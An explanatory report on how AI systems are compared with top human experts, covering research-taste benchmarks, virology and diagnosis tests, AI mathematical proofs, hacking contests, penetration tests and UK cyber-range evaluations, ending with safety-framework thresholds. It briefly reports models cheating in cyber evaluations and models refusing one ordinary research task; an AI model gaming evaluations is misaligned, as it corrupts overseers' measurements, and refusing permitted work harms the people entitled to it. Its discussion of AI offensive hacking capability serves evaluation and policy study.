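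The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for fall 2026 to replace the 2024 baseline. In mid-November, Alexander was still citing the July comparison. Good Judgment fears that another single round would also soon be out of date. It would prefer a continuing contest in which people can update their forecasts and decision-makers propose the questions.

### The best all-rounder and the best at each task

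The best all-round person can score far below a composite of the best person at each task. In 2018, for example, the French athlete Kevin Mayer set a decathlon world record of 9,126 points. Under the decathlon's scoring rules, the individual world records in the ten events add up to about 12,700 points, 39 percent more. Mayer ran the 100 metres in 10.55 seconds, nearly a second slower than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58.

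A machine that scored 1,000 points in every event would total 10,000 and easily beat Mayer, but it would lose all ten events to the record holders, each of whom would score more than 1,100. Whether it had surpassed "the best human" would depend on whether the phrase meant Mayer or the record holders.

Benchmarks also contain composite baselines. The combined FrontierMath score of 35 percent covers a third more problems than the best team solved. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's forecast uses a "committee of domain experts", a group baseline that ranks above a single expert and that no individual has to match.

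*ARC-AGI-3* defines a "best first-run playthrough" that combines the fewest actions by any participant on each level. Such a composite reflects luck as well as specialised skill. In the earlier example of ten equally good players whose results vary by 20 percent, the best player on each level would typically use about 31 percent fewer actions than average. Nobody in the group could match that result over a whole game, since a different player would usually get lucky on each level.

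Lehmann and colleagues compared the AI with the best single attempt at each game, so their baseline can combine different people across games but not across the levels of one game. They could not look for the best all-round player because the released data do not link a person's attempts at different games. They did not need to for Opus 5, because it matched or beat the best attempt at every game and so did at least as well as each participant on all the games that person played.

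## Science and research tasks

It is hard to compare an AI with the best human scientist because no title or rating list identifies the best living virologist or machine-learning researcher. Scientists seldom work on the same problem under the same conditions, and it can take years to find out whose approach was right. Evaluators can recruit specialists to attempt artificial research tasks, or wait for an AI to produce a result that no person has produced.

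The best performers also matter more in science than in most jobs, because a field often advances by its best result rather than its average one. If fifty teams look for a proof and one finds it, the whole field can use it. An AI that outperforms 99 percent of researchers might add little to a field in which the other 1 percent make most of the discoveries.

Having more researchers can sometimes make up for lower ability. Suppose the best researcher in a field has a 20 percent chance of solving a problem within a year, and a researcher at the 99th percentile has a 1 percent chance. If 100 researchers at the 99th percentile work on it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. A company that can run 100 copies of an AI at that level might therefore outperform the best researcher. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their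 combined chance of success is lower than that of 100 independent people. Adding more researchers or copies at that level also doesn't help if the problem needs an idea that nobody at the 99th percentile would have.

### Choosing experiments in AI research

The most direct comparison with expert researchers comes from AI research. *TasteVal*, which P-Zero Research published in October 2026, measures part of what researchers call taste, the ability to pick good problems, design experiments and interpret the results. It doesn't test the ability to pick problems, because everybody gets the same eight, on subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. In an example that the developers kept out of the test, the task is to select the best training set of 500 million tokens (word fragments) from a pool ten times as large, in nine languages.

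The person or model being tested describes each experiment in words instead of writing code. A separate AI agent, the same one for everybody, then programs the experiment, runs it and reports the results. This separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computation on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and last up to 120 hours.

P-Zero Research recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It paid them to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours before they started, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. The main result is a ratio:

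compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach the same score

A model that needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2.

Of the 20 models tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.30 and a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier often varies enormously between them. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68, with an interval from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may not have beaten the experts. Both models refused one task. Leaving that task out for everybody lowers Opus 5.5's multiplier only slightly, to 2.25.

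An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including salary. For the price of one expert attempt, a company could run the model 32 times and keep the best result, which would probably raise its score further.

The test also favours the models because every task gives quick, reliable feedback as a score, which real research often lacks. When P-Zero Research withheld the scores on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and 0.54 probably understates how the model compares with people, because the experts had worked with the scores. The strongest experts were more careful about chance than Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment. They began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that.

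Neither the models nor the experts invented anything. P-Zero Research had an AI model sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes. "Tuned" submissions adjust a known recipe, "composed" ones combine known parts, "modified" ones substantially change a part, and "invented" ones include a part that does not exist in the literature. None of the submissions was classed as invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The experts' submissions were 20 percent tuned, 72 percent composed and 8 percent modified. The test therefore does not show that people are more inventive than models, and 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to develop a new idea and make it work.

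The win over the experts also falls short of the best-individual standard. With 24 experts and eight tasks, the baseline for each task is typically the best of about three people, and the best of three randomly chosen people is on average only at the 75th percentile. These experts were well qualified, but the field has many thousands of researchers, and there is no evidence that the best of them took part.

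### How far ahead the best researchers are

To estimate where Opus 5.5 would rank in the whole field, one needs to know how widely research taste varies. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had to put a number on this for its model of AI progress. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines a "Superhuman AI Researcher" as an AI whose research taste matches the top human researcher's. The forecast therefore depends on how far the top researcher is from an ordinary one. (The name is slightly generous, since matching the best person isn't the same as outperforming them.)

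The project's model gives the median researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7. The top researcher in a group of a thousand would make about as much progress as a median researcher who could run 3.7 times as many experiments. The model assumes that each standard deviation of ability multiplies taste by the same factor, about 1.53. A survey of AI researchers fitted that assumption reasonably well, but it had only 12 responses, and the project warns against relying on it much.

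*TasteVal* reports that the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since. The 3.7-fold gap is log₂(3.7), or about 1.89, doublings, so an AI would close it in about 6 months at the recent pace, or about 26 months at the earlier one.

| Gap in research taste | Ratio | Time at a 3-month doubling | Time at a 14-month doubling |
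|---|---|---|---|
| Median to 99th percentile | 2.7 | 4.3 months | 20 months |
| 99th to 99.9th percentile | 1.4 | 1.4 months | 6.5 months |
| Median to 99.9th percentile | 3.7 | 5.7 months | 26 months |

If the recent pace continued, a safety rule tied to the 99th percentile of AI researchers would therefore take effect about six weeks before one tied to the 99.9th percentile. At the earlier pace, the gap would be more than six months.

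This is an illustration rather than a forecast. It assumes that taste in the AI Futures Project's sense is the same as efficiency on eight small tasks. The recent doubling time is also uncertain (95 percent interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), so crossing the whole gap could take 3 to 9 months. And the speed-up appears only in the compute multiplier. When models are measured by the quality of their final result, regardless of how long it took, their score relative to the expert has doubled steadily since 2023, every 14.6 months. This may be because scores rise slowly towards the end of an attempt, so a model that is only slightly better can match the expert's final score many hours earlier.

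The same assumptions give a rough estimate of how Opus 5.5 ranks among researchers. If the experts were a random sample of researchers, the best of three would typically have about 1.4 times the median taste. A researcher at the 99th percentile would then have a multiplier of about 1.9 on *TasteVal*, and one at the 99.9th percentile about 2.6. Opus 5.5, at 2.30, has perhaps passed the 99th percentile but not the best person in a group of a thousand, although the confidence interval runs from roughly the 88th percentile to well beyond any researcher in a field of that size. If the experts were better than a random sample, Opus 5.5 would rank higher.

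Whether the remaining gap matters depends on how a laboratory uses its best people. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI replaces every researcher it outperforms, and the laboratory's overall research taste is the average across the remaining researchers and the AIs. An AI at the 99th percentile then provides nearly all of the benefit. But senior researchers choose directions for everyone else. If a few people with exceptional taste decide what a thousand others work on, their influence is much greater than their share of the staff, and humans will still make the most important decisions until AI matches those few.

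When P-Zero Research put its own doubling time into the AI Futures Project's model, the probability of a runaway process rose from 51 to 88 percent. In such a process, better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research faster than the last. P-Zero Research calls this a naive extrapolation. The extrapolation assumes that skills the test does not measure, such as choosing which problems are worth solving, improve just as quickly.

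There is some evidence that AI models are worse than researchers at judging research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell good proposals for AI safety research from worse ones. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had clear preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for researchers and 50 percent for guessing.

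But *TASTE* could not recognise a model with better judgement than the researchers, because it scores models against the researchers' preferences, just as many tests of medical AI score them against expert labels. *TasteVal* avoids this problem by running experiments that produce a score. However, it can cover only problems that give an answer within days, while the value of a research direction may take years to become clear.

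### Virologists and physicians

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025, is designed to give an AI model's percentile among virologists. It covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, which virologists learn largely by doing the work. Each virologist received questions from their own specialities and could use the internet. The researchers then compared each AI model with each virologist on only the questions that virologist had answered.

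The virologists answered an average of 22.1 percent of their questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent on the whole test and outscored 94 percent of the virologists on their own sets of questions. This comparison is demanding for the model because each virologist answered only questions in their own field. Giving everyone the same questions would have favoured the model, since no virologist specialises in every branch of virology.

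Short question sets make such percentiles hard to interpret. If every virologist would get 22 percent right in the long run and the model would get 44 percent, luck alone would still let roughly one virologist in ten equal or beat the model when each comparison covered 20 questions. A model measured at the 94th percentile could therefore be better than every virologist on the panel, or several of them could be better than the model. Longer question sets would distinguish the two cases but take more of the experts' time.

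Some developers use only part of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out the 172 of the 279 questions that require images and gives an expert average of 21.1 percent on the rest. From an average alone, a reader can tell whether a model beats the typical expert, but not whether it beats 60 percent of experts or 99 percent. The report also covers a newer test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which concentrates on pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. Expert percentiles would be harder to obtain for this test because relatively few virologists have worked with such pathogens.

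In medicine, a recent comparison with physicians also uses averages. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of a set of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 percent for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80 percent of the time and the physicians 47 percent. In Microsoft's first study of the system, released in June 2025, physicians worked without reference materials and averaged 20 percent on cases from the same journal, while the system scored up to 85.5 percent. The system's lead was smaller in 2026 mainly because the physicians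 did better, and the reference materials may have helped them.

These averages do not show how the system compares with the best physicians. If physicians' accuracy follows a bell curve, the system is above their 99th percentile as long as the standard deviation is less than about 20 percentage points on the hard cases and 14 on the emergency cases. Even then, the comparison would be with generalists. A specialist in the patient's disease might do much better on a hard case, although a patient with an undiagnosed illness does not know which specialist to see.

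Comparing AI with the average professional is more useful in medicine than in research. Most patients see an ordinary physician, and they don't benefit from an excellent diagnosis given to someone else at another hospital. In mathematics, everyone can use a proof once one person has found it. A patient choosing between MAI-DxO and the local doctor has little reason to care whether the world's best diagnostician would beat both.

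### Results that no person has achieved

A third standard is to achieve something that no person has achieved, such as solving a problem that the best people in a field have worked on for decades without success. This standard requires no human baseline. AI met it repeatedly in mathematics in 2026.

According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), OpenAI announced in May that one of its models had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known question about distances between points. In September the company solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In October it released 706 significant results at once.

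The September problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem. They needed about 88 hours. Translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step, took another 17 hours.

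On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below any given point can differ from a known estimate. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several checking programs accepted all of it.

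People can barely read the proof so far. The newsletter writer Alberto Romero reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) that Alpöge's attempt to write it out in ordinary mathematics ran to more than 250,000 pages. The proof settled whether the hypothesis is true, but it has not yet given mathematicians the new ideas they had hoped a proof would contain.

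Unsolved problems can show how AI compares with the best humans in ways that timed tests cannot. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad have four and a half hours for three problems that the organisers already know how to solve. The best people and the best models now both get full marks, and a mathematician who needs three years to find a great theorem might do badly. An unsolved problem doesn't limit how much ability can be measured in this way. The reference population includes everybody who has ever worked on it, including the greatest mathematicians of the past, and they had as much time as they wanted. The AI cannot have memorised the answer if nobody has found it. Evaluators also don't need to recruit human participants, and if the proof is written in Lean, they don't need an expert as good as the AI to grade it.

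The results also came much sooner than people expected. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. After the Navier–Stokes result, superforecasters gave a 10 percent probability that another Millennium problem would fall by the end of the year. Anyone who waits for this standard may therefore get very little warning before an AI meets it.

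It can be hard to establish that no person had already achieved a result, or that the AI achieved it alone. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's announcement, describes a dispute over who was first. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems for almost a year with AI models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI started its agents on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It said it had not seen the pair's work, but could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Even a rumour can help, because it suggests that a solution exists and is worth the expense of looking for.

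A person also contributed to the Riemann proof, so it does not show that Claude alone surpasses the best mathematician. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to the full problem, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Hours after his announcement, news came of a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and shown to other mathematicians months before. They are still checking it. If it is right, a person without AI proved the hypothesis first, and Alpöge's proof would not strictly meet the standard, although it would be no less impressive.

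A single success does not show how reliable an AI is, because people hear much less about the failures. OpenAI ran its agents on every open Millennium problem and a few others. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens, of which about 130 billion went to Navier–Stokes. They also worked on the Riemann hypothesis, which stayed open until November. A test with a fixed set of questions would count each of those failures, but an announcement of a breakthrough mentions them briefly, if at all.

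Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though the company used an internal model whose cost is unknown. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million, about 23,000 times the cost of an average attempt by Opus 5.5 on *TasteVal*. This difference in budget may partly explain why AI produced new mathematics in 2026 but invented nothing in P-Zero Research's experiments.

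An AI can also meet this standard without being better than people overall. Suppose people have solved 900 of 1,000 problems, and an AI has a 20 percent chance of solving any given one, however hard people find it. The AI would solve about 200, far fewer than people have, but about 20 of those would be problems that nobody had solved before. Open problems are the ones people have failed to solve, so they favour any system whose strengths differ from ours. Computers have met a weak form of the standard for decades without being considered better mathematicians than people. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, by using a computer to check far more cases than a person could check by hand.

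The 2026 results are much stronger evidence of ability, because the AI systems found ideas as well as checking cases, and solved hundreds of problems. But nearly all of it comes from mathematics, where a computer can verify an answer and a model can practise on an unlimited supply of problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said the Riemann hypothesis was the result people had named in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Williams thinks Yudkowsky may be right, but that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. If so, an AI could prove the hardest theorems and still be worse than an experienced researcher at judging which experiment is worth running, as Fable 5's 60 percent on *TASTE* suggests.

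## Cybersecurity tasks

Hacking allows more direct comparisons between AI and people than most sciences do, because thousands of people enter hacking contests and many companies pay outsiders for the flaws they report. But hackers have no world champion or common rating list, so evaluators use substitutes such as the fastest team's time, a contest rank, a panel of professionals or a place on a leaderboard.

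### The fastest team on each challenge

In a capture-the-flag contest, the organisers hide a secret string, called the flag, in a program, an encrypted file or a practice server. Teams score points by finding the weakness that lets them read the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions and rates the difficulty of each by its first-solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve it. The times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

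Comparing AI with first-solve times means comparing it with the best team on each challenge. Different teams can come first on different challenges, so perhaps no single team could match all 40 times.

A larger contest also tends to have a faster best time, even if its teams are no better on average. Suppose each standard deviation of skill halves the time a team needs, and skill follows a bell curve. The fastest of 100 teams would then typically take about a sixth of the median time, and the fastest of 1,000 about a ninth. Judged by the fastest time, the same challenge would seem about 1.7 times as hard in the smaller contest. If the clock starts when the contest opens, the time also includes any hours the fastest team spent on other challenges first.

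These problems matter less when first-solve time is used only to sort challenges by difficulty. In 2024, leading models succeeded in most attempts at challenges with first-solve times of up to 11 minutes and, without hints, solved none with longer times. But the usual Cybench score doesn't measure how quickly a model solves a challenge. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), for example, allows three submissions per challenge and averages the results of three runs. A model could therefore get full marks and still be slower than the fastest team on every challenge.

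### Rank in hacking contests

An AI's rank in a live contest can be converted to a percentile if the number of competitors is known. In early 2025, the training company Hack The Box and the research group Palisade Research held an "AI vs Human" contest with 20 challenges. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper by the makers of an AI agent called CAI, reports that the agent had solved 19 challenges and was sixth overall after three hours, when its makers stopped it. Other teams kept playing, and *CAI* (2025), an earlier paper on the agent, reports that it finished in the top 20.

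According to *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), 403 teams registered for the contest, but only 158 solved at least one challenge. The best AI team was in the top 5 percent of registered teams and the top 13 percent of teams that solved a challenge. Four AI agents solved 19 challenges each, so their order in the ranking depended only on speed.

CAI did much worse in a second contest, where it solved 20 of 62 challenges and came 859th. Another AI agent came 3,199th, so there were at least that many entrants, and CAI did better than at least 73 percent of the field.

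Anthropic, which enters its Claude models in hacking contests, notes that these range from events for school students to finals for professionals. In July 2026, an AI entrant came 18th in the general division of the final of Codegate, an international contest in Seoul, according to a Korean news report (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*). It finished well below the best human team, but even a low-ranked finalist may be above the 99th percentile of everyone who enters hacking contests, because finalists are a select group.

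The clearest comparison with the best humans came at Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest in November 2025, where teams with AI and teams without it attempted the same 36 challenges. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one human-only team solved all 36, while the best team with AI solved 32. The best teams with AI worked three to four times faster, so a contest that rewarded only speed could have had a different winner. Leading models have improved a great deal since then, so the result does not show that the best human teams are still ahead.

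Contest ranks are also becoming harder to interpret because many of the strongest competitors now use AI. In Hack The Box's main 2026 event, 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents. An AI's rank in such a contest compares it with both unaided people and people using AI. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, so the number of challenges solved cannot distinguish between them. Three teams solved every challenge in 2025 and two did in 2024, though the challenges changed from year to year.

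### Ten professionals on a live network

Contest challenges are usually small and self-contained, whereas a company's network may have thousands of machines, any of which may have no flaw to find. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) used a real network of about 8,000 machines at a large university. They paid ten penetration testers, professionals who break into systems with the owner's permission, $2,000 each to look for flaws for up to ten hours. They gave their own AI system, ARTEMIS, the same instructions and counted only what it found in its first ten hours.

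Each valid flaw earned points for technical difficulty and between one and eight points for severity. The best human tester scored 111.4. A version of ARTEMIS that combined several models came second with 95.2, ahead of the other nine testers, the best of whom scored 90.0. Another version, which used only GPT-5, scored 53.2 and beat five of the ten testers.

The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 for a professional. The abstract mentions both the second place and a cost of $18 an hour, but the $18 figure is for a different version, which placed in the middle of the group.

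A rank among ten testers is weak evidence of a rank in the whole profession. Even if the testers were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from the 55th percentile of professionals to above the 99th for the second-placed version, and from about the 19th to the 81st for the cheaper version. The sample was not random, because Lin and colleagues recruited through referrals and professional communities and then selected ten applicants. They acknowledge that ten people are too few for meaningful significance tests.

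The ranking also depends on small differences. Only 5.2 points separated the stronger version of ARTEMIS from the next tester, and a single critical flaw is worth eight points for severity alone. ARTEMIS would have come third by difficulty points or by the number of valid flaws. The system seems to have done about as well as the top few of these ten people, but the study could not show whether it was nearly as good as the best penetration tester in the world.

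The test was more realistic than a contest but still unlike a real attack. The university's IT staff knew about it and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. Commercial tests usually last one to two weeks, and a longer test might have favoured the human testers. The best of them tended to build on a flaw after finding it, while ARTEMIS reported it and moved on. About 18 percent of the reports from the stronger version of ARTEMIS were false alarms, while eight of the ten human testers made no invalid or duplicate reports.

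### Bug-bounty leaderboards

Under a bug bounty, a company pays anybody who reports a flaw in its products. Platforms that run these programmes rank the participants, so their leaderboards appear to identify the world's best hackers. In June 2025, an AI system from the company XBOW reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, one of the largest platforms, after submitting about a thousand reports.

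The number of reports matters because a leaderboard adds up points, and a participant can collect them with a few hard discoveries or many easy ones. Lin and colleagues modelled their severity points on bounty payments, giving eight for a critical flaw and two for a minor one. On that scale, somebody who finds 21 minor flaws gets 42 points and ranks above somebody who finds five critical flaws and gets 40, even if only a handful of people could have found those five.

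Working time also affects leaderboard rank. A person might work 40 hours a week, while an AI can run for all 168, and on many machines at once. Even on one machine, the AI could match the person's total while earning points at less than a quarter of the person's hourly rate. First place on a leaderboard therefore shows that the AI had the highest total output among participants, which is a form of the best-individual standard, but not that it had the most skill.

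The reference population also leaves out many strong hackers. People who work for intelligence agencies or sell flaws privately have little reason to report flaws for a bounty. A fairer test of skill would have every participant search the same software for the same number of hours, then compare the serious flaws they found.

### "Expert" tasks and simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models differently, with 95 short hacking tasks in four levels of difficulty, including "apprentice" and "expert". The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes an expert task as one "requiring up to 10 years of experience". A model first completed an expert task in 2025. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that by spring 2026, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4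 percent of attempts at this level and Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6 percent.

Years of experience don't establish whether someone is in the top percentile or is the best in the field. Half of the people with ten years' experience are below the median of that group, and a brilliant hacker may have only three years. "Up to" ten years also sets no minimum. A model that passes every expert task is probably better than most working professionals at short tasks of this kind, but its percentile and its distance from the best human are unknown.

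The institute also estimates how long human experts would need for the tasks that models can complete. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the institute found that this length, at 80 percent reliability, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. As with METR's time horizons, the date when models reach a given task length depends on which experts are timed. If the world's fastest hacker needs a quarter of the time those experts need, models will reach any given length two doublings, or about nine months, later when tasks are timed by that hacker. The delay would be shorter if progress has sped up, and the institute said that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both beaten the trend.

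Short tasks do not test whether a model can plan a whole attack, so the institute also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company. The institute estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete it, and later raised the estimate to 20 hours. It did not measure either time, and a 17-hour run would be slower than an expert by the first estimate but faster by the second.

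| Simulated network | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small company) | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Later version of Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Later version of Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (well-secured company) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

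The AI Security Institute published the last three results on 1 December 2026. Its earlier ranges contained a weak route deliberately left for models to find. Zero Energy has stronger security and no such route (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which puts its success rate above 78 percent with 95 percent confidence. Its median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

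The test is much more useful for comparing models with each other than for comparing them with people. GPT-5.6 Sol came first on The Last Ones in an earlier comparison, covered in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, but failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Some news coverage compared GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, just over five hours, with the five months people had spent on the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that people spent those months building the test, not trying to pass it. Comparing models with human attackers would require elite teams to attempt the same network from the same starting point.

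That starting point was easier than the institute had intended, because a configuration mistake gave the models some access to internal systems, as if an attacker had already got in. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders, and the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The institute still concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines that rating in terms of hardened targets rather than human skill.

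Other choices in the test can change the same model's measured ability. On the AI Security Institute's earlier ranges, raising the limit on how much text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent. A model can also pass by cheating, and *Updates on AISI's work* lists a July 2026 finding that cheating occurred in all of the institute's cyber evaluations.

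The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving real systems. The model solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. This is a large improvement, but the count doesn't show how many people could have done better.

### How unequal hackers are

The ten penetration testers provide a little evidence on whether elite hackers are far ahead of excellent ones. Their scores averaged 61 with a standard deviation of 28, and the best tester scored about 1.8 standard deviations above the average. On a bell curve, the best of ten people is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The scores therefore show no sign of a heavy tail, but a random group of ten has only about a 10 percent chance of including anyone from the top 1 percent.

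The NeuroGrid contest covered many more people. Teams with AI solved 3.2 times as large a share of the challenges as teams without it across the whole field, but only 1.69 times as large a share among the top 5 percent of teams. The ratio of the top teams' share to the overall share was therefore about 1.9 times as large for teams without AI as for teams with it.

Part of this narrowing must come from the limit of 36 challenges. If the top human teams solved more than 31 percent of them, the top AI teams could not have solved 3.2 times as many. Open contests also attract teams that barely try, as in the "AI vs Human" contest, where 245 of the 403 registered teams solved nothing. Such teams make the differences in skill between participants look larger than they are.

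Bounty payments are much more concentrated. HackerOne reported in 2020 that nine people had each earned more than $1 million through the platform, which had paid out about $100 million in total, so these nine had received at least 9 percent of the money. Under an exponential distribution, the top nine of 1,000 earners would receive about 5 percent, and the top nine of 10,000 would receive less than 1 percent. HackerOne had hundreds of thousands of registered users, so the tail of earnings is almost certainly heavier than exponential.

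Earnings also reflect hours, years on the platform and the choice of well-paying companies, so they probably exaggerate differences in skill. If one hacker finds flaws twice as fast as another, works three times as many hours and chooses programmes that pay twice as much, the first will earn 12 times as much. The payments show that a few people produce an outsized share of paid discoveries, but not how much harder their best discoveries are than other people's.

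Credit for finding the most serious flaws would be better evidence of skill, especially if other experts had missed those flaws for years. But the first person to report a flaw usually gets all the credit, even though someone else might have found it a week later. There is good evidence that hackers' output is heavy-tailed, but much weaker evidence that their underlying skill is.

### Many cheap attempts

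An attacker often needs only one way in and can usually tell when an attempt has worked, so repeated attempts at moderate skill can find what a single elite attempt misses. For example, the ten human penetration testers together found 49 different valid flaws, but no individual found more than 13. Most of them found the same two flaws, but their other findings mostly differed. The nine testers who scored below the winner found 36 flaws that the winner missed.

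Repeated attempts cost far less with AI than with human experts. The $2,000 that Lin and colleagues paid each tester would pay for about 11 ten-hour runs of the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS, or about 12 median solves of Zero Energy by GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that succeeds in only two out of ten attempts, as GPT-5.5 did on The Last Ones, can still be a serious threat if ten attempts cost less than a day of an expert's time.

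As in research, though, copies of one model may all overlook the same thing. Both versions of ARTEMIS missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten testers found, because reaching it required a graphical interface that the system handled badly. Both also found a flaw on an old server that every tester missed. Running either version ten more times might not have changed these results much. When Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so it was mainly failing to recognise what to look for. An attacker could find more flaws across repeated runs by varying the instructions or using several models.

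Defenders can also shut an attacker out after a failed attempt. Suppose a moderately skilled attacker has a 20 percent chance of getting in on each attempt, a 30 percent chance of being detected and shut out, and a 50 percent chance of achieving nothing. The attacker's chance of getting in before being caught cannot exceed 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3), or 40 percent, regardless of the number of attempts. An elite attacker with a 60 percent chance of success and a 5 percent chance of detection per attempt would eventually get in 92 percent of the time.

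The institute's simulated networks had no security team to respond in this way, so they do not show how much of the elite attacker's advantage remains against a defended target. But an attacker can search for flaws in publicly available software on private machines, where no defender sees the failed attempts. A model well below the best human can then make thousands of attempts, limited by its budget and by the flaws that every copy of the model overlooks.

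## The human comparisons written into safety frameworks and laws

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a framework that ties safeguards to capability thresholds. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI was still applying the thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in September 2026.

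The companies wrote these thresholds themselves and can change them. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans for each threshold from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone.

### Biological and chemical weapons

For weapons of known types, Anthropic and OpenAI base their thresholds on how much an AI helps people with little training. Anthropic's threshold applies to a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's High threshold concerns "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Google's threshold is also based on how much an AI helps, but it describes the people helped by their resources rather than their skill, as "low to medium resourced actors".

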